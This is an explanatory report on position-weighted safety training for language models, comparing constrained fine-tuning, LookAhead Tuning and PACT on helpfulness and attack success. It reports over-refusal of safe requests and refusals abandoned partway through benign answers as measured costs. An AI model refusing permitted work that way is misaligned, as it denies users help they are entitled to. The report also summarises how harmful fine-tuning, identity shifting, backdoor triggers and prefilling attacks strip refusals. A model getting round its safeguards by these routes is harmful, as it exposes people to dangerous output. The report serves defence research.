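# The helpfulness costs of position-weighted safety training

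## How position enters a safety loss, and what counts as a cost

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. It follows pretraining and overlaps with the training that teaches the model to follow instructions. Most safety training treats every word of a response alike. Position-weighted safety training varies the strength of the training signal, or of a limit on how far the model may change, according to where a word stands in the response. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several such methods, mostly to make refusals harder to undo or get around. Training that changes a model's refusals can also change its ordinary answers, and any resulting loss of helpfulness is the cost of the method.

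### The loss as a sum over positions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the response so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It produces a response by repeatedly picking a token and appending it.

Training on a written example uses the same probabilities, with the right answer already known. At position t the model gives some probability p(y_t | x, y_<t) to the token y_t that the example contains, where y_<t stands for the response tokens before it. The penalty at that position is minus the logarithm of this probability, so a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss for the response is the sum of these penalties. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the sum, and the gradient gives that direction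 along with the size of the push. Position weighting puts a multiplier in front of each term:

L = Σ_t w_t · [−log p(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Uniform weighting sets w_t = 1 for every t. Setting w_t = 3 for the first five tokens and 1 afterwards makes an error in those five count three times as much as the same error later. Setting w_t = 0 keeps a token in the context but doesn't train the model to produce it.

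These multipliers differ from another weight that appears in nearly every safety-training recipe. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal, writes the ordinary safety-tuning loss as α times the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, plus (1 − α) times the loss on benign requests paired with good answers. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety and may make the model less useful. This is uniform weighting, because α multiplies whole examples and every token inside a refusal still has the same weight. The benign examples, called benign anchor data, are included to preserve helpfulness, and position-weighted methods commonly include them too.

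Some methods instead put the weight on a constraint on how far the model has moved, usually measured by KL divergence. At a given position, this is the sum over the vocabulary of p(v) · log[p(v)/q(v)], where p(v) and q(v) are the two models' probabilities for token v. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If p is 90% and 10% for two possible tokens and q is 50% for each, the divergence is about 0.37.

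### Why researchers weight by position

The main reason is a finding that safety training had changed how two chat models begin a response to a harmful request but had left the rest much as it was. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT with their base models. Using 330 harmful instructions with prewritten harmful answers, they computed the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token of the answer. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. They named this pattern shallow safety alignment.

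A companion experiment shows why such a model can still pass an ordinary safety test. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues then tested base models, which had no safety training, by starting their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. Pretraining had already taught the models how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to supply the opening.

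Their explanation was that people who write training examples do not naturally write an answer that starts out harmful and then refuses. They also pointed to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own responses. A model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for how it would continue from one. Three later papers look for the cause in the gradients.

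Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal weakens later in the response. Early tokens feed into every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. On Llama 3.1 8B, they found a KL divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. This extends the 2024 pattern to a newer model, though again a small open one. Their argument would apply to training on any text, not just refusals.

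*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses training that minimises expected harm while penalising KL divergence from the base model. Young proves that the gradient at position t equals the covariance between the expected harm once token t is known and the direction in parameter space that makes that token more likely. If the first k tokens settle whether a response is harmful, later tokens cannot change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero at every position after k. Young calls k the harm horizon.

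Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use "autoregressive consistency" to mean the tendency of next-token prediction to continue in whatever direction a text has taken. They assume that after some position the base model gives the next token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, and they show that the gradient from later positions then shrinks in proportion to √ε. Their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B support the direction of this effect but not its size. The probability climbs steeply after the opening tokens, but the values they discuss are around 0.5, not close to 1, and they describe the evidence as a "soft" analogue of the assumption. At 0.5, the theorem's bound on how sensitive the output probabilities are is so loose that any distribution satisfies it.

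All three accounts agree that late positions receive little training signal, but they differ on what would fix this. Bach and colleagues describe incomplete learning that further targeted training could finish. Young's result implies that more data or longer training under the same objective would not help, because that objective provides no signal beyond the horizon. The accounts also differ somewhat in the kinds of training they cover. Young analyzes an objective built on a harm score, while Lyu and colleagues study imitation of written refusals and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

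The late-position divergence of 0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B seems to conflict with Young's simpler model, which predicts almost none. A fuller version, in which all positions share the same parameters, allows some late divergence but predicts that it has no safety benefit, so the aligned model would be no more likely than the base model to switch to a refusal after a harmful opening. Young proposes measuring both quantities at each position, which would help distinguish the accounts.

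*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) accepts the 2024 finding but does not treat shallowness as a fault to repair. Its defence intervenes only at a few early positions, where it replaces the refusal opening with an explicit assessment and decision.

Young's analysis also gives a theoretical reason to expect helpfulness to fall. Alignment at more positions requires more total divergence from the base model, and Young suggests that some fluency or knowledge may be lost as a result. How much is an open question that only tests of helpfulness can settle. The extra divergence in Young's objective comes from training on harmful openings, and a model could in principle change a great deal there and hardly at all on benign requests.

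### Three ways to use position

One family of methods constrains the early tokens. Qi and colleagues' constrained fine-tuning strongly limits how far the probabilities of a response's first five tokens can move from the aligned model's, and limits later tokens much more weakly.

Another family of methods trains the model to refuse at later positions. In the simplest form, the safety recovery example, the context contains the first tokens of a harmful answer. The loss excludes those tokens, and the model learns to refuse from that point on.

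Token-importance weights depend on how much a token matters to refusing, regardless of its position. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, W-DOOR, that gives extra weight to words such as "cannot".

Two papers illustrate the variety in this last family. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a student model to match a teacher, and sets each w_t to the product of the teacher's confidence in its token and how far the student is from choosing the same one. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks the vocabulary by importance to safety and, during later fine-tuning, constrains only the top-ranked tokens, at every position of the answer. Neither rule uses position, but the words that matter most in an ordinary refusal tend to come first, so importance weights will often act as early-position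 weights.

### Four costs, and the tests that can miss them

The cost that papers report most readily is a lower score, after safety training, on a standard benchmark of knowledge, reasoning or instruction-following.

Weaker results after downstream fine-tuning are a separate problem, which can't be detected from the model's scores before fine-tuning. Companies often fine-tune an aligned model on their own task, such as summarising chats or writing database queries. A constraint that protects refusals during that training may also stop the model from learning the task fully.

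Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could have answered safely and helpfully. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model rejected toxic prompts and how often it rejected safe ones. The models differed in their training, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of position weighting. It does mean that a reported safety gain is incomplete without an over-refusal rate.

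The remaining cost is refusing partway through a benign answer. A model that has learned to break off after a harmful opening might also break off after a harmless one, and half a set of instructions can leave a user worse off than a refusal at the start. Young lists a related limitation, that refusing partway may sometimes be worse than finishing the response and adding context.

Six tests recur in this literature, and each is blind to something.

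| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Over-refusal and abandoned answers, since the usual scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options and the model writes no response |
| HellaSwag | Accuracy in choosing the most plausible of four endings to a short passage | Over-refusal and abandoned answers, for the same reason |
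| GSM8K | Correct final answers to school-level maths word problems | Over-refusal, since sums rarely resemble harmful requests; an abandoned solution looks like a wrong one |
| SAMSum | Summaries of chat conversations, scored by ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words with a human summary | Over-refusal, and lost ability at anything except summarising |
| AlpacaEval | How often a judge model prefers the response to a reference model's, on open-ended instructions | Over-refusal of borderline requests, and weaker results after fine-tuning |
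| XSTest | How often the model refuses safe prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones | Lost knowledge or skill, weaker fine-tuning, and the point in the response at which a refusal began |

Some of these scores are hard to compare between papers. Qi and colleagues ran AlpacaEval against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and kept Llama-2's safety-focused system prompt, which they say can push win rates below those on the public leaderboard. Their paper uses GSM8K and SAMSum as tasks for customers' fine-tuning, so those scores measure downstream quality, whereas a GSM8K score from a model without such fine-tuning would measure general ability.

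XSTest results need the most careful interpretation. The test has 250 hand-written safe prompts, and Cui and colleagues consider it too easy for newer models because Llama-3-70b answers nearly all of them properly. But Zhao and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.409 for Llama-3-8B before their training. Model size may explain part of the gap. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, and counting them would raise the refusal rate. Whatever the cause, the change in refusal rate between training methods within a single paper is more informative than the rate itself.

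### Three baselines

A helpfulness cost is the difference between the safety-trained model's score and a baseline model's score, so its size depends on the baseline. Papers use three baselines, often without distinguishing them: the untouched model, a model after ordinary fine-tuning or ordinary safety tuning, and a model trained by the same method with all positions weighted equally. The scores below are invented and represent accuracy on one benchmark.

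| Model | Score | Cost of position-weighted training against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 60 | 5 points |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 56 | 1 point |
| Same method, uniform weights | 53 | −2 points (a gain) |
| Position-weighted method | 55 | – |

A paper could truthfully report a loss of five points, a loss of one, or a gain of two, depending on the comparison. The five-point loss is the effect of all the extra training, including whatever any further training on that data would have done. The one-point loss is the effect of choosing this method over the standard one. Only the comparison with uniform weights isolates the effect of position, and only if both runs use the same data, the same benign anchor data and the same length of training.

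The untouched model is an even worse baseline for downstream fine-tuning. Customers fine-tune because the model is not yet good at their task, so almost any fine-tuned model beats the untouched one, even if the constraint prevents half of the possible improvement. The fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the same data without the constraint.

Baselines can differ even within one paper. Qi and colleagues compare constrained fine-tuning with both the untouched model and standard fine-tuning, but they measure the effect of safety recovery examples on AlpacaEval only against the untouched model. In the main results of Zhao and colleagues, the row labelled SFT, for supervised fine-tuning, already includes recovery-style examples, so it isn't ordinary safety tuning. They describe it as equivalent to the method of Qi and colleagues. Subtracting W-DOOR's score from that row therefore compares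 two position-dependent methods and misses any loss of helpfulness they share.

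## Fine-tuning quality when the first tokens are held in place

When a company fine-tunes a chat model on its own data, the opening of the response tends to change more than the rest, even if every example is harmless. Qi and colleagues traced this to a mismatch in style, because Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas a company's examples usually start with the answer. The model therefore gives the first few tokens of each example a low probability, which makes the loss and the gradient large at those positions.

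Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on SAMSum's chat summaries and tested it on HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions from their earlier measurements. After ten training steps, the attack success rate, which is the share of instructions that the model answered harmfully, had risen from 1.5% to 22.1%. By the end of the run, after more than 600 steps, it was 25.5%. Researchers use the term "attack success rate" even when the fine-tuning data is harmless and there is no attacker. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that oversized updates to the opening of ordinary answers carry over to the opening of refusals. Constrained fine-tuning is meant to limit the updates to these opening tokens.

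### How the constraint works

For a training response y to a prompt x, Qi and colleagues minimise

L = −Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · d_t)

with d_t = log p(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p₀(y_t | x, y_<t). Here p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the original aligned model, so d_t is the rise in the training token's log probability. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β_t sets how strict the limit is at position t.

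The effect is easier to see in the gradient. Standard fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every training token, and this objective applies the same push multiplied by

w_t = 2σ(−β_t · d_t)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so d_t is zero and every token has a weight of 1 for any value of β. As a token's probability rises, its weight falls, and a larger β makes it fall faster.

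| Change in the token's probability | d | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.37 times the original | −1 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| No change | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 2.7 times the original | 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Rises to 20 times the original | 3 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.005 |

If a token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.27, d is about 1. The model then keeps learning that token at 95% of the normal strength when β = 0.1, but at only 24% when β = 2. The weight is never negative, so the objective can slow the rise in a token's probability but not reverse it. If the probability drops below its original value, the weight rises above 1, towards a maximum of 2, and training restores the probability faster.

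Qi and colleagues derive the loss from a reinforcement-learning objective with a KL penalty at each token, and they also work out both extremes of β. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus a constant. When β is very large, the loss penalizes the model only if a training token has become less likely than it was originally, so training does not push the model to learn anything new at that position.

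The published setting is β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 from the sixth onwards. This leaves later tokens almost unconstrained. If the probability of one rises from 0.01 to 0.9, its weight ends at about 0.78.

The design is weak at the start of training. Every weight is 1 when d is zero, so the first step is the same as in standard fine-tuning, and on SAMSum the first few steps caused most of the damage. Qi and colleagues therefore added a warmup, in which the learning rate (the size of each training step) rises linearly over the first ten steps.

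### Losses on three ordinary tasks

Qi and colleagues tested the method on SAMSum, GSM8K and SQL Create Context, where the model turns a question into a database query. They scored both the SAMSum summaries and the SQL queries by ROUGE-1. Each model trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, and the scores are averages of three runs. The share of the gain lost is the difference between the standard and constrained fine-tuning scores, divided by the improvement from standard fine-tuning.

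| Model and task | Original score | Standard fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning | Share of gain lost | Attack success, standard | Attack success, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SAMSum | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 6% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SQL | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | under 1% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 27% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
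| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, SAMSum | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 | none | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, SQL | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 5% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, GSM8K | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | none | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Qi and colleagues call the constrained scores comparable to the standard ones, which seems fair for summaries but too generous for maths on Llama-2. There the score drops from 41.7 to 37.4, a loss of more than a quarter of the 16.2 points that standard fine-tuning had added. The strong limit on the first tokens is probably not the only cause, because roughly half of the loss appears even with β at 0.1 at every token position.

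It is unclear why maths suffers most, though scoring may be part of the reason. ROUGE-1 gives partial credit for a summary with a few wrong words, while GSM8K scores only the final number, so one slip in a chain of sums loses all the credit. ROUGE-1's leniency also makes the SQL result less reassuring than it looks, because a query with one wrong column name can overlap almost completely with the reference and still fail when run.

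Gemma's results are better, with no loss on SAMSum or GSM8K. But standard fine-tuning raised Gemma's attack success rate only from 1.8% to 2.9% at worst, so the constraint had little harm to prevent. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama-2's learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶ against 2 × 10⁻⁵), which might partly explain this small increase. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that the harm done by fine-tuning on selected harmless examples grew with the learning rate and levelled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵. The Gemma runs therefore can't show whether the constraint would still preserve task performance on a model that fine-tuning made much less safe.

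### A second run on Llama-2, with larger losses

In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used constrained fine-tuning as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and optimiser settings as Qi and colleagues. Standard fine-tuning scored about the same in both papers, but constrained fine-tuning scored lower than it had in Qi and colleagues' paper. On GSM8K it scored 35.56 against 42.91 for standard fine-tuning, losing 45% of the gain from standard fine-tuning. On SAMSum it scored 50.06 against 52.74, losing about 10%.

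The safety benefit was also much smaller. Liu and colleagues report the share of safe responses, which converts directly into an attack success rate because they count harmful responses in the same way. After SAMSum training, the attack success rate was 30.9% without the constraint and 30.3% with it. After GSM8K training, the rate was already low without the constraint, at 3.3%, and fell to 1.2% with it.

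A missing warmup would explain the SAMSum figure. When Qi and colleagues removed the warmup from their constrained run, attack success after SAMSum was 23.1%, practically the same as the 23.4% for standard fine-tuning. This explanation is a guess, because the appendix to *LookAhead Tuning* lists the learning rate, epochs, batch size and AdamW momentum values, but not whether warmup was used.

Leaving out warmup doesn't explain the lower maths score, since Qi and colleagues' constrained model got 37.2 on GSM8K without it and 37.4 with it. Liu and colleagues always picked the most probable next token when generating answers, while Qi and colleagues sampled. But the standard scores are close (42.9 and 41.7), so this difference could explain the gap only if it lowered the constrained model's score alone. Different β values are another possible explanation, since the appendix doesn't list them.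 Across the two papers, the constraint lowers Llama-2's GSM8K score by somewhere between four and seven points.

### What the constraint adds to a warmup

Warmup is an ordinary optimiser setting that anyone can use without the constraint. Qi and colleagues tested all four combinations of warmup and the constraint, each on or off, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate first, then the score on the customer's task if there is one.

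| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Standard with warmup | Constrained, no warmup | Constrained with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% / 51.7 | 3.8% / 51.9 | 23.1% / 50.2 | 3.2% / 50.1 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% / 99.1 | 3.3% / 99.1 | 2.0% / 98.6 | 3.2% / 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% / 41.7 | 2.9% / 41.6 | 3.1% / 37.2 | 2.0% / 37.4 |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
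| Backdoor poisoning, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |

On harmless data, warmup alone accounts for nearly all of the reduction in attack success, and it does not lower task performance. Adding the constraint lowers attack success by a further 0.6 points on SAMSum, 0.1 on SQL and 0.9 on GSM8K. With 330 test instructions, 0.9 points is about three responses. The GSM8K attack rates varied by about half a point between runs, so even this small benefit is not very certain. The constraint also lowers maths accuracy by 4.2 points.

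This changes how to read the main results. Set against standard fine-tuning without warmup, the constraint seems to cut attack success after SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.2% for 1.6 points of summary quality. Set against standard fine-tuning with warmup, it cuts it from 3.8% to 3.2% for 1.8 points. The second comparison is the fair one, because both runs then have the same learning-rate schedule. (SQL is an odd case, in which the constraint worked without any warmup. The two measures evidently overlap in a way that depends on the data.)

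When the fine-tuning data was harmful, warmup alone made no difference. Attack success was 89.4%, compared with 4.6% when warmup was combined with the constraint. Against backdoor poisoning, the constraint reduced attack success from above 80% to about 10%, with or without warmup. A customer with harmless data gets almost no safety benefit from the constraint, since warmup alone would have kept the model about as safe.

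Qi and colleagues suggest using the objective in commercial fine-tuning services, such as OpenAI's, where customers upload their own data. A provider that can't tell in advance which uploads are harmful would have to apply the constraint to everybody, which would reduce task quality for honest customers. Whether losing a quarter of a maths gain is acceptable depends on how well the provider can screen uploads in other ways, which these runs didn't measure.

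Qi and colleagues also found a cost when they repeated the experiment on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had first trained on safety recovery examples. With warmup in both runs, the constraint lowered the GSM8K score from 41.2 to 36.9 and the SAMSum score from 51.9 to 50.1. This model was already more robust, and standard fine-tuning with warmup left attack success at or below 1.5% on all three harmless datasets.

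### Putting the opening in the prompt

Liu and colleagues' own method, LookAhead Tuning, changes the training data and leaves the loss function as it is. In one version, they append the first six tokens of the correct answer to the prompt, after the words "The answer begins with:". For a maths problem about reading speed, for example, the prompt ends with the solution's opening words, "In one hour, there are". The model can copy those tokens, so it gives them a high probability from the start, and their loss produces little gradient even though every position still has a weight of 1.

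The drawback of this version is that the prompt gives away part of the answer. The other version uses a fixed phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", instead of the real opening, and puts it both in the prompt and at the start of the answer. The phrase takes up the sensitive first positions, and the real answer follows in full. After training, users write prompts as normal, without a preview.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K score (share of gain lost) | Attack success after GSM8K | SAMSum score (share of gain lost) | Attack success after SAMSum |
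|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.69 | 0.6% | 25.07 | 0.6% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 42.91 | 3.3% | 52.74 | 30.9% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 35.56 (45%) | 1.2% | 50.06 (10%) | 30.3% |
| Preview of the real opening | 38.21 (29%) | 1.5% | 51.08 (6%) | 5.2% |
| Preview of a fixed phrase | 40.79 (13%) | 0.6% | 51.69 (4%) | 3.3% |

Both previews reduced fine-tuning quality less than constrained fine-tuning did in the same paper, and on SAMSum both were far safer. The fixed phrase was the better of the two throughout and took only 2.6% more training time than standard fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original model on harmful answers was much lower over the first four tokens than with the other methods, as the explanation predicts.

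When Liu and colleagues included a longer preview of the real answer in the GSM8K prompts, the model became safer but worse at maths. The wording of the fixed phrase mattered less, and even a string of random letters caused only a slight decline.

Another method tested for comparison was self-distillation, in which the model rewrites the training answers in its own words before learning from them, with no special attention to position. Attack success after fine-tuning on SAMSum fell to 7.3%, but the summary score was only 30.89, so most of the improvement from fine-tuning was lost. Protecting the opening tokens seems to sacrifice less of that improvement.

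Liu and colleagues didn't compare the previews with standard fine-tuning that used warmup. In Qi and colleagues' runs, warmup alone gave 3.8% attack success after SAMSum with no loss of quality, which would be hard for any preview to beat. The previews also gave only partial protection. Under a prefilling attack, the fixed-phrase model's attack success after SAMSum was 43%, compared with 69% for standard fine-tuning and about 10% for the original model. Liu and colleagues tested only a Llama model, so it isn't known whether previews work as well on other models.

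### Newer models

*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) tests constrained fine-tuning on five more recent models of 3 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, and the 7B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5. The constrained model beat the standard one on GSM8K in all five cases, by 1.4 to 6.2 points, so the cost seems to disappear on that benchmark.

This is weak evidence about how much the constraint limits the benefits of fine-tuning, because four of the five models got worse at GSM8K after standard fine-tuning on it. Qwen2.5-7B fell from its original score of 89.2 to 74.1, and to 79.3 with the constraint. A method that keeps a model close to where it started will naturally help when training makes the model worse. But customers would have no reason to want that training, and it produced no gain for the constraint to reduce. Only Qwen2.5-3B improved, from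 64.7 to 66.6 with standard fine-tuning and 72.9 with the constraint. That result favours the constraint, but attack success also rose, from 14% to 20%.

The training was also much heavier than in the Llama-2 experiments, with 20 epochs at five times the learning rate. The two columns may differ in more than the constraint. Goel and colleagues say in their general description of the experiments that they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but say elsewhere that the constrained baseline used full fine-tuning.

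On the other four models, the constraint reduced attack success after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The rate fell from 12.3% to 3.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.7% to 1.3% on Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 29.0% to 22.3% on Phi-3.5-mini and from 14.3% to 12.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. Without a run that used warmup alone, it's hard to tell how much of this reduction required the constraint.

A better test of how much the constraint reduces helpfulness comes from their experiments on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, mixed with 1% to 9% harmful examples. The constrained model had a lower AlpacaEval win rate than the standard one in all 25 combinations of model and mixture, by one to six percentage points and by three on average. Attack success fell from 63–95% to 3–12%. These runs extend to newer models the Llama-2 finding that the constraint greatly reduces attack success when some of the data is harmful.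 Their results don't include the original models' win rates, so we can't tell what fraction of the improvement from fine-tuning those three points represent.

The protection depends on the learning rate here too. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on harmful data at rates from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the constraint weakened sharply towards the top of that range. This is consistent with the warmup results, since a large step can change the model a lot before the weights fall.

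Their own proposal treats every token position the same. It estimates how harmful each batch of training data is and pulls the model more strongly towards its original behaviour when the estimate is high. This addresses the problem of honest customers getting worse models because of safeguards meant to protect everyone. In the Alpaca mixtures it lowered win rate by two points on average, compared with three for constrained fine-tuning, and attack success was lower in all 25 combinations. The comparison comes from the method's inventors, and the difference in win rate is small, but it suggests that a provider able to recognise risky data may not need to hold every customer's opening tokens in place.

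## Position weights compared with one constraint for every token

All the losses in helpfulness described so far come from comparing constrained with unconstrained fine-tuning. That comparison doesn't show whether the position weights are worth using, because one limit applied equally to every token might protect the model just as well and reduce helpfulness less. Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat by keeping their objective but replacing the position-dependent β with a single value for the whole response.

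### Three uniform settings on Llama-2

The β values tested were 0.1, 0.5 and 2. The first three numeric columns give attack success after fine-tuning on harmful data, and the last three give task scores after fine-tuning on ordinary data.

| Setting | Harmful examples | Identity shifting | Backdoor poisoning, trigger present | GSM8K | SAMSum | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 0% | 1.7% | 25.5 | 25.5 | 14.9 |
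| Standard fine-tuning | 88.9% | 79.5% | 90.9% | 41.7 | 51.7 | 99.1 |
| Position-weighted β | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 37.4 | 50.1 | 98.5 |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 39.4 | 51.7 | 99.1 |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 34.8 | 49.8 | 98.6 |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.1 | 42.5 | 92.6 |

The position-weighted setting uses β = 0.1 from the sixth token onwards, so it differs from the uniform 0.1 run only in the first five tokens. Tightening the constraint on those tokens cut attack success after fine-tuning on harmful examples from 86.2% to 4.6%. It also lowered scores by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 1.6 on SAMSum and 0.6 on SQL. These drops are the ablation's closest estimate of how much the position weights alone reduce task performance.

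Applying β = 2 to the whole response lowered attack success by another four points, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1. A maths solution runs to dozens of tokens, nearly all of them after the fifth. The tokens whose probability has to rise most are the numbers and operations the model used to get wrong, and a β of 2 nearly halts training on them. Small error rates also compound over a chain of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60% of ten-step problems, but at 80% per step it solves about 11%.

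Slow learning can't fully explain the collapse, because a model that learned nothing would have kept its original score of 25.5. Training with β = 2 on every token made the model worse. Qi and colleagues report the collapse but don't explain it. Perhaps the model picked up some of the dataset's terse solution style without learning to calculate in it. A large β doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its original ability, because the objective only slows the rise in each training token's probability and leaves the probabilities of other tokens free to shift.

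With β = 0.1 at every token, training is close to standard fine-tuning and gives similar protection. Compared with warmup alone, this weak uniform constraint lowered attack success by only three to six points on the three harmful datasets (assuming its runs also used the warmup, as the position-weighted run did), and it still reduced GSM8K accuracy by 2.2 points.

### Costs at the same level of safety

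Methods are best compared at about the same attack success, because any defence reduces helpfulness less as it gets weaker. The uniform 0.1 setting scores two points higher than position weighting on GSM8K, but that result alone doesn't show that it is the better method.

None of the uniform runs matches the 4.6% attack success rate that position weighting gave after fine-tuning on harmful examples. A uniform β of 0.5 gave 7.2% and a β of 2 gave 0.5%, so the matching value should lie between them. GSM8K accuracy fell with each increase in β. If it falls steadily, accuracy at the matching value would be below the 34.8 measured at β = 0.5. Position weighting scored 37.4, so its advantage at equal safety would be at least 2.6 points. The case for position weighting is stronger on the other two harmful datasets, where a uniform β of 0.5 left attack success more than twice as high as position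 weighting did.

The case for position weighting is weaker on summaries and SQL, where using β = 0.5 for every token scored within 0.3 points of it. A slightly larger uniform β might have matched the safety of position weighting with almost no loss in score on these tasks, but Qi and colleagues tested no value between 0.5 and 2.

On the three harmless datasets, the choice of β made little difference to safety. Attack success was between 1.5% and 4.0% in all four constrained settings, and warmup alone had already brought it into that range.

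The ablation has no error bars. In the repeated runs behind the main results, the position-weighted setting varied by 0.3 points on GSM8K and by 0.5 points in attack success after harmful examples. If the uniform runs were about as stable, gaps of 2.6 points are unlikely to be noise. But the ablation covers only one model from 2023, one position schedule and three uniform values, and tuning both the schedule and the uniform value might widen the gap or close it.

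### Constraining refusal words at every position

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* starts from the same trade-off, in which a weak KL penalty over the whole vocabulary fails to protect refusals and a strong one keeps the model from learning the customer's task. Its method, PACT, limits the penalty to certain words instead of certain positions.

1. An aligned model answers harmful questions, and its base model then reads the same answers. At every position, PACT subtracts the base model's probability for each vocabulary token from the aligned model's. The average difference for a token, over all positions and questions, is its safety score.
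2. The 50 tokens with the highest scores keep those scores as weights, and every other token gets zero. For Qwen2.5-7B the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and the comma.
3. During fine-tuning, at every position of the answer, PACT multiplies the original aligned model's probabilities by these weights and rescales them to sum to one. This is the target.
4. The penalty is the KL divergence between the target and the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the same 50 tokens. PACT averages it over positions, multiplies it by 3 and adds it to the ordinary loss.

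The weights change the penalty's target as well as its strength. Suppose the aligned model gives two tokens equal probability and their weights are 3 and 1. The target is then 75% and 25%, so the penalty is above zero even for a model that hasn't changed. The penalty also pushes the model towards the words most typical of refusals, which might make it refuse more than it originally did. The experiments measured task accuracy and attack success, which wouldn't reveal any extra refusals of safe requests.

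PACT also adjusts for harmful training examples. A partly written harmful answer lowers the reference model's probability for refusal words, which makes its scores unreliable. PACT therefore computes the reference scores again without the user's prompt and blends the two sets of scores, giving the no-prompt scores a share of σ(I₁ − I₂). I₁ is the fraction of the 50 tokens that the fine-tuned model needs to cover 90% of its probability on those tokens, and I₂ is the same fraction for the reference model without the prompt. A larger fraction means a less confident refusal.

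The formula is meant to leave harmless examples mostly alone, but it doesn't quite do this. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so the no-prompt share can't fall below about 27%, and it is 50% when the fractions are equal. The blend stays at full strength for a set number of opening tokens and then fades exponentially, so this part of the method depends on position, although the token weights don't.

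The experiments mixed 4,500 task examples with 500 harmful ones. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model and task | Original model | Standard fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 56.6 / 7.0% | 81.7 / 94.5% | 56.0 / 80.0% | 80.9 / 29.5% |
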